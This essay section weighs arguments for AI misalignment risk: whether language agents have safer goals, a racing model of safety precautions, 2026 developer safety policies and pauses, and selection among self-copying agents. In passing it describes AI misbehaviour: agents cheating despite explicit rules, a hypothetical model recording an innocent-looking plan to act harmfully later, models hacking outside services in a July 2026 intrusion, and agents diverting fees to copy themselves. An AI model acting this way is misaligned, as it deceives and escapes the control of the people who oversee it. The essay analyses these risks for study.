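### Do language agents have safer goals?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that one way of building agents largely avoids both mistakes. They define a language agent as a language model in a loop, plus text files that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. In one experiment they describe, these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for votes.

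The developer of a language agent can state the goal in a sentence, such as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", instead of turning it into a scoring rule. The model has enough knowledge of the world to infer that flipping a brick over doesn't count. A language agent that has to open chests can also infer that keys are only a means of opening them, so it won't keep collecting keys after it has opened every chest. Its plans are in ordinary sentences, so a person or another model can check them before it acts.

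Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the effect on risk with Carlsmith's probabilities for a catastrophe from loss of control, assuming that people build artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board. They give two sets of reductions:

| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Smaller reductions | Larger reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI | 40% | 20% | 4% |
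| Some AI seeks power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The reductions are illustrative, and they have to account for the chance that developers build something other than language agents. If other kinds of AI still carry Carlsmith's 10% risk, a total risk of 0.05% requires Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to be at least 99.5% sure that developers will build language agents. A total of 1.9% requires them to be at least 81% sure. The smaller reductions therefore seem easier to defend.

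Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves identify the main threat to that assumption: language agents might struggle with tasks that require practice, which would give developers an incentive to go back to reinforcement learning. They suggested restricting it to separate modules for narrow skills. But leading developers now use reinforcement learning on the language model itself, because it makes better agents. These agents still have a goal written in English, but they also have whatever goals they picked up in training. Competition has therefore removed some of what made the design safer, even though developers still use it.

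They also considered whether the language model might have its own goals and use the agent to pursue them. They thought this unlikely, because the model wouldn't know it was part of an agent and could store a long-term plan only in files that people can read. That was reasonable for models trained only to predict text or chat. But a model that has practised for months as part of an agent can probably recognise that it is part of one, and it could record an innocent-looking plan that led it to the same harmful action later.

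Thorstad accepts much of the case for language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood the instruction better than a simple scoring rule could. But its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act as an agent under pressure, since the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated despite an explicit rule against it.

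The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) says that language agents face a higher risk of goal misgeneralisation, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the risk is lower. Both could be right, because they mostly make different comparisons. The survey compares language agents with language models that only produce text, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them with agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. A language agent may understand its task better than an agent trained from scratch, and still do more damage than a chatbot when it misunderstands.

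Another critic, Yum, argues that AI that is easy to align is also easy for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replies that the paper's main claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. That is fair, but the objection matters under competition. If a retailer tells a refund agent to wear down honest customers, an agent that follows written instructions perfectly will do it. Its conduct is then misaligned, even though its goals are exactly what the retailer wanted.

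Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical solution, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. If it worked, it would avoid most of this problem. But it would be a kind of tool AI, so it would have to withstand the same pressure toward autonomy as every other tool.

### A model of racing

Developers who know their training might instil the wrong goals can take precautions, but these take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

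Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

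Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, so that

*e × s ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n,* or *s = μ ÷ (e × n).*

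If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The other versions of the model let teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *μ* = 1, the chance of a disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
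| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These races become more dangerous with more rivals, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks. The danger also depends on how much the technology rewards cutting corners. If *μ* is 4, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners, five teams with an enmity of 1 and no information face a 20% risk instead of 80%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, merging teams, and steering research toward approaches where recklessness gains little.

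The model explains why teams take fewer precautions, but it assumes that AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1, no information and *μ* = 1, it gives a 50% risk of disaster. Suppose instead that AI built without precautions causes a disaster 80% of the time. Precautions then prevent less, so by the same reasoning the teams take only half as many, and the risk rises to 60%. If such AI causes a disaster 10% of the time, the teams take no precautions, but the risk is only 10%.

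The pressure to cut corners can exist under any training method, but the resulting harm depends heavily on the method. A slightly safer method could even make things worse by encouraging recklessness. Because the racing model doesn't specify what the disaster is, it can support a claim about any kind of misalignment that precautions would have prevented.

The model also has a single winner and a single disaster. Developers in 2026 release new models every few months, watch each other's accidents and can lose customers, so they have reasons for caution that the teams in the model lack.

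### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, came close to promising that the company would leave the race if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

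Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

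This is good evidence that competition can weaken promises about safety, but weaker evidence that it has reduced safety work. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in anticipation. It also added regular public risk reports and a plan for outside experts to review some of them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers "competitive pressures" an oversimplified but not wrong explanation, and reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word.

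Karnofsky, who helped develop such policies in 2023, defended the change. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that one original aim of the policies was to make companies work urgently on safeguards because missing their own standard would be embarrassing. This doesn't require an unbreakable promise, but the standard does have to stay in place when meeting it becomes inconvenient. A company that can rewrite its standard has less reason to be embarrassed.

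The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match them. Anthropic makes no firm commitment to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, though it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

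Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's policy is less extreme, but its firmest promises also apply when keeping them would set it back least in the race.

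OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, in which its models also hacked four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. The strictest controls covered the Astra models and other cybersecurity work, because Astra might reach a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI also began to monitor more of its models' tool use.

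So a leading developer can slow down by itself without dropping out of the race, which is unexpected under the simplest version of the racing argument. But OpenAI paused only after its models had caused trouble, and it had its own reasons to act, since further break-ins could have brought lawsuits and regulation. It is harder to tell whether a developer would pause for months over a danger that hadn't yet appeared, the kind of pause Anthropic no longer promises when a rival is close behind.

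### Selection after people lose control of copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI that reproduced freely would come to resist people. Lo and Zhao show how alignment could then disappear in lineages that can restore themselves without human help. This doesn't require anyone to train AI badly. The copies only have to meet Lewontin's conditions.

Suppose a company lets its refund agents spend their fees on servers and start new copies of themselves. Agents that spend all their fees on copies grow in number by 10% a month, while agents that give a fifth of their fees to the company grow by 8%. Relative to the second kind, the first nearly doubles in three years and grows about ninefold in ten, even though nobody taught the agents to keep their fees. But the company would have years to notice the missing fees, and it could end the arrangement as long as it could still switch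 the agents off.

The difficult part is explaining how people lose control of copying. If AI takes that control against people's wishes, it is already behaving badly, so one of the other premises would have to explain why it first did so, because the selection that follows can't. The July break-in shows that agents can escape their limits while pursuing a target that people set, without wanting copies of themselves.

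Bales and colleagues note that people may also willingly hand power to AI because it is useful, and that AIs, being easy to copy, could gain power through sheer numbers if they cooperated. This version isn't circular, but the commercial case for handing over power is weaker than the case for autonomy. A retailer that needs more refund agents on a busy day can have ordinary software start them, up to a fixed limit. It gains little by letting the agents decide how many to run.

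Developers have not treated self-copying as the central danger. Under its first policy, Anthropic required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. In October 2024 it made this ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required those safeguards. The four capability thresholds in its February 2026 policy cover chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), sabotage, and automated research. This may be reasonable if self-copying is dangerous only in combination with other abilities, but it falls well short of the central control that Müller and colleagues want.

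If people did lose control of copying, the training method would matter little. Parasites evolved even from Tierra's hand-written programs. Those parasites had no desire to spread, so the premise that people lose control of copying supports claims about behavior and outcomes much better than claims about goals.

### Training methods and senses of misalignment

The premises depend on one another. Power-seeking requires a fault in an AI's goals, which training might introduce. Racing makes developers less likely to find the fault. Selection can spread bad conduct widely, but only after something else has weakened people's control. The table shows how far each premise applies to three ways of building an agent, and which sense of misalignment it supports.

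| Premise | Reinforcement learning | Text predictor in a loop | Hand-written pipeline | Sense of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power helps with most long-term goals | Applies if the agent plans far ahead | Applies if its task is long-term and it plans well | Rarely applies, as most pipelines don't plan | Conduct, and outcomes if the AI is powerful, but only if its goals are already wrong or unbounded |
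| Training instils the wrong goals | Strongest evidence | Less evidence, and the faults may come from imitation | Doesn't apply, though the rules may be bad | Goals, and the conduct that follows from them |
| Races reduce precautions | Applies, with high stakes if wrong goals are likely | Applies, with stakes that depend on the model | Applies, but faults are easier to find | Any, if precautions would have prevented it |
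| Selection continues after people lose control of copying | Applies if copies vary and inherit their differences | Applies on the same condition | Applies on the same condition, as in Tierra | Conduct and outcomes, with little support for goals |
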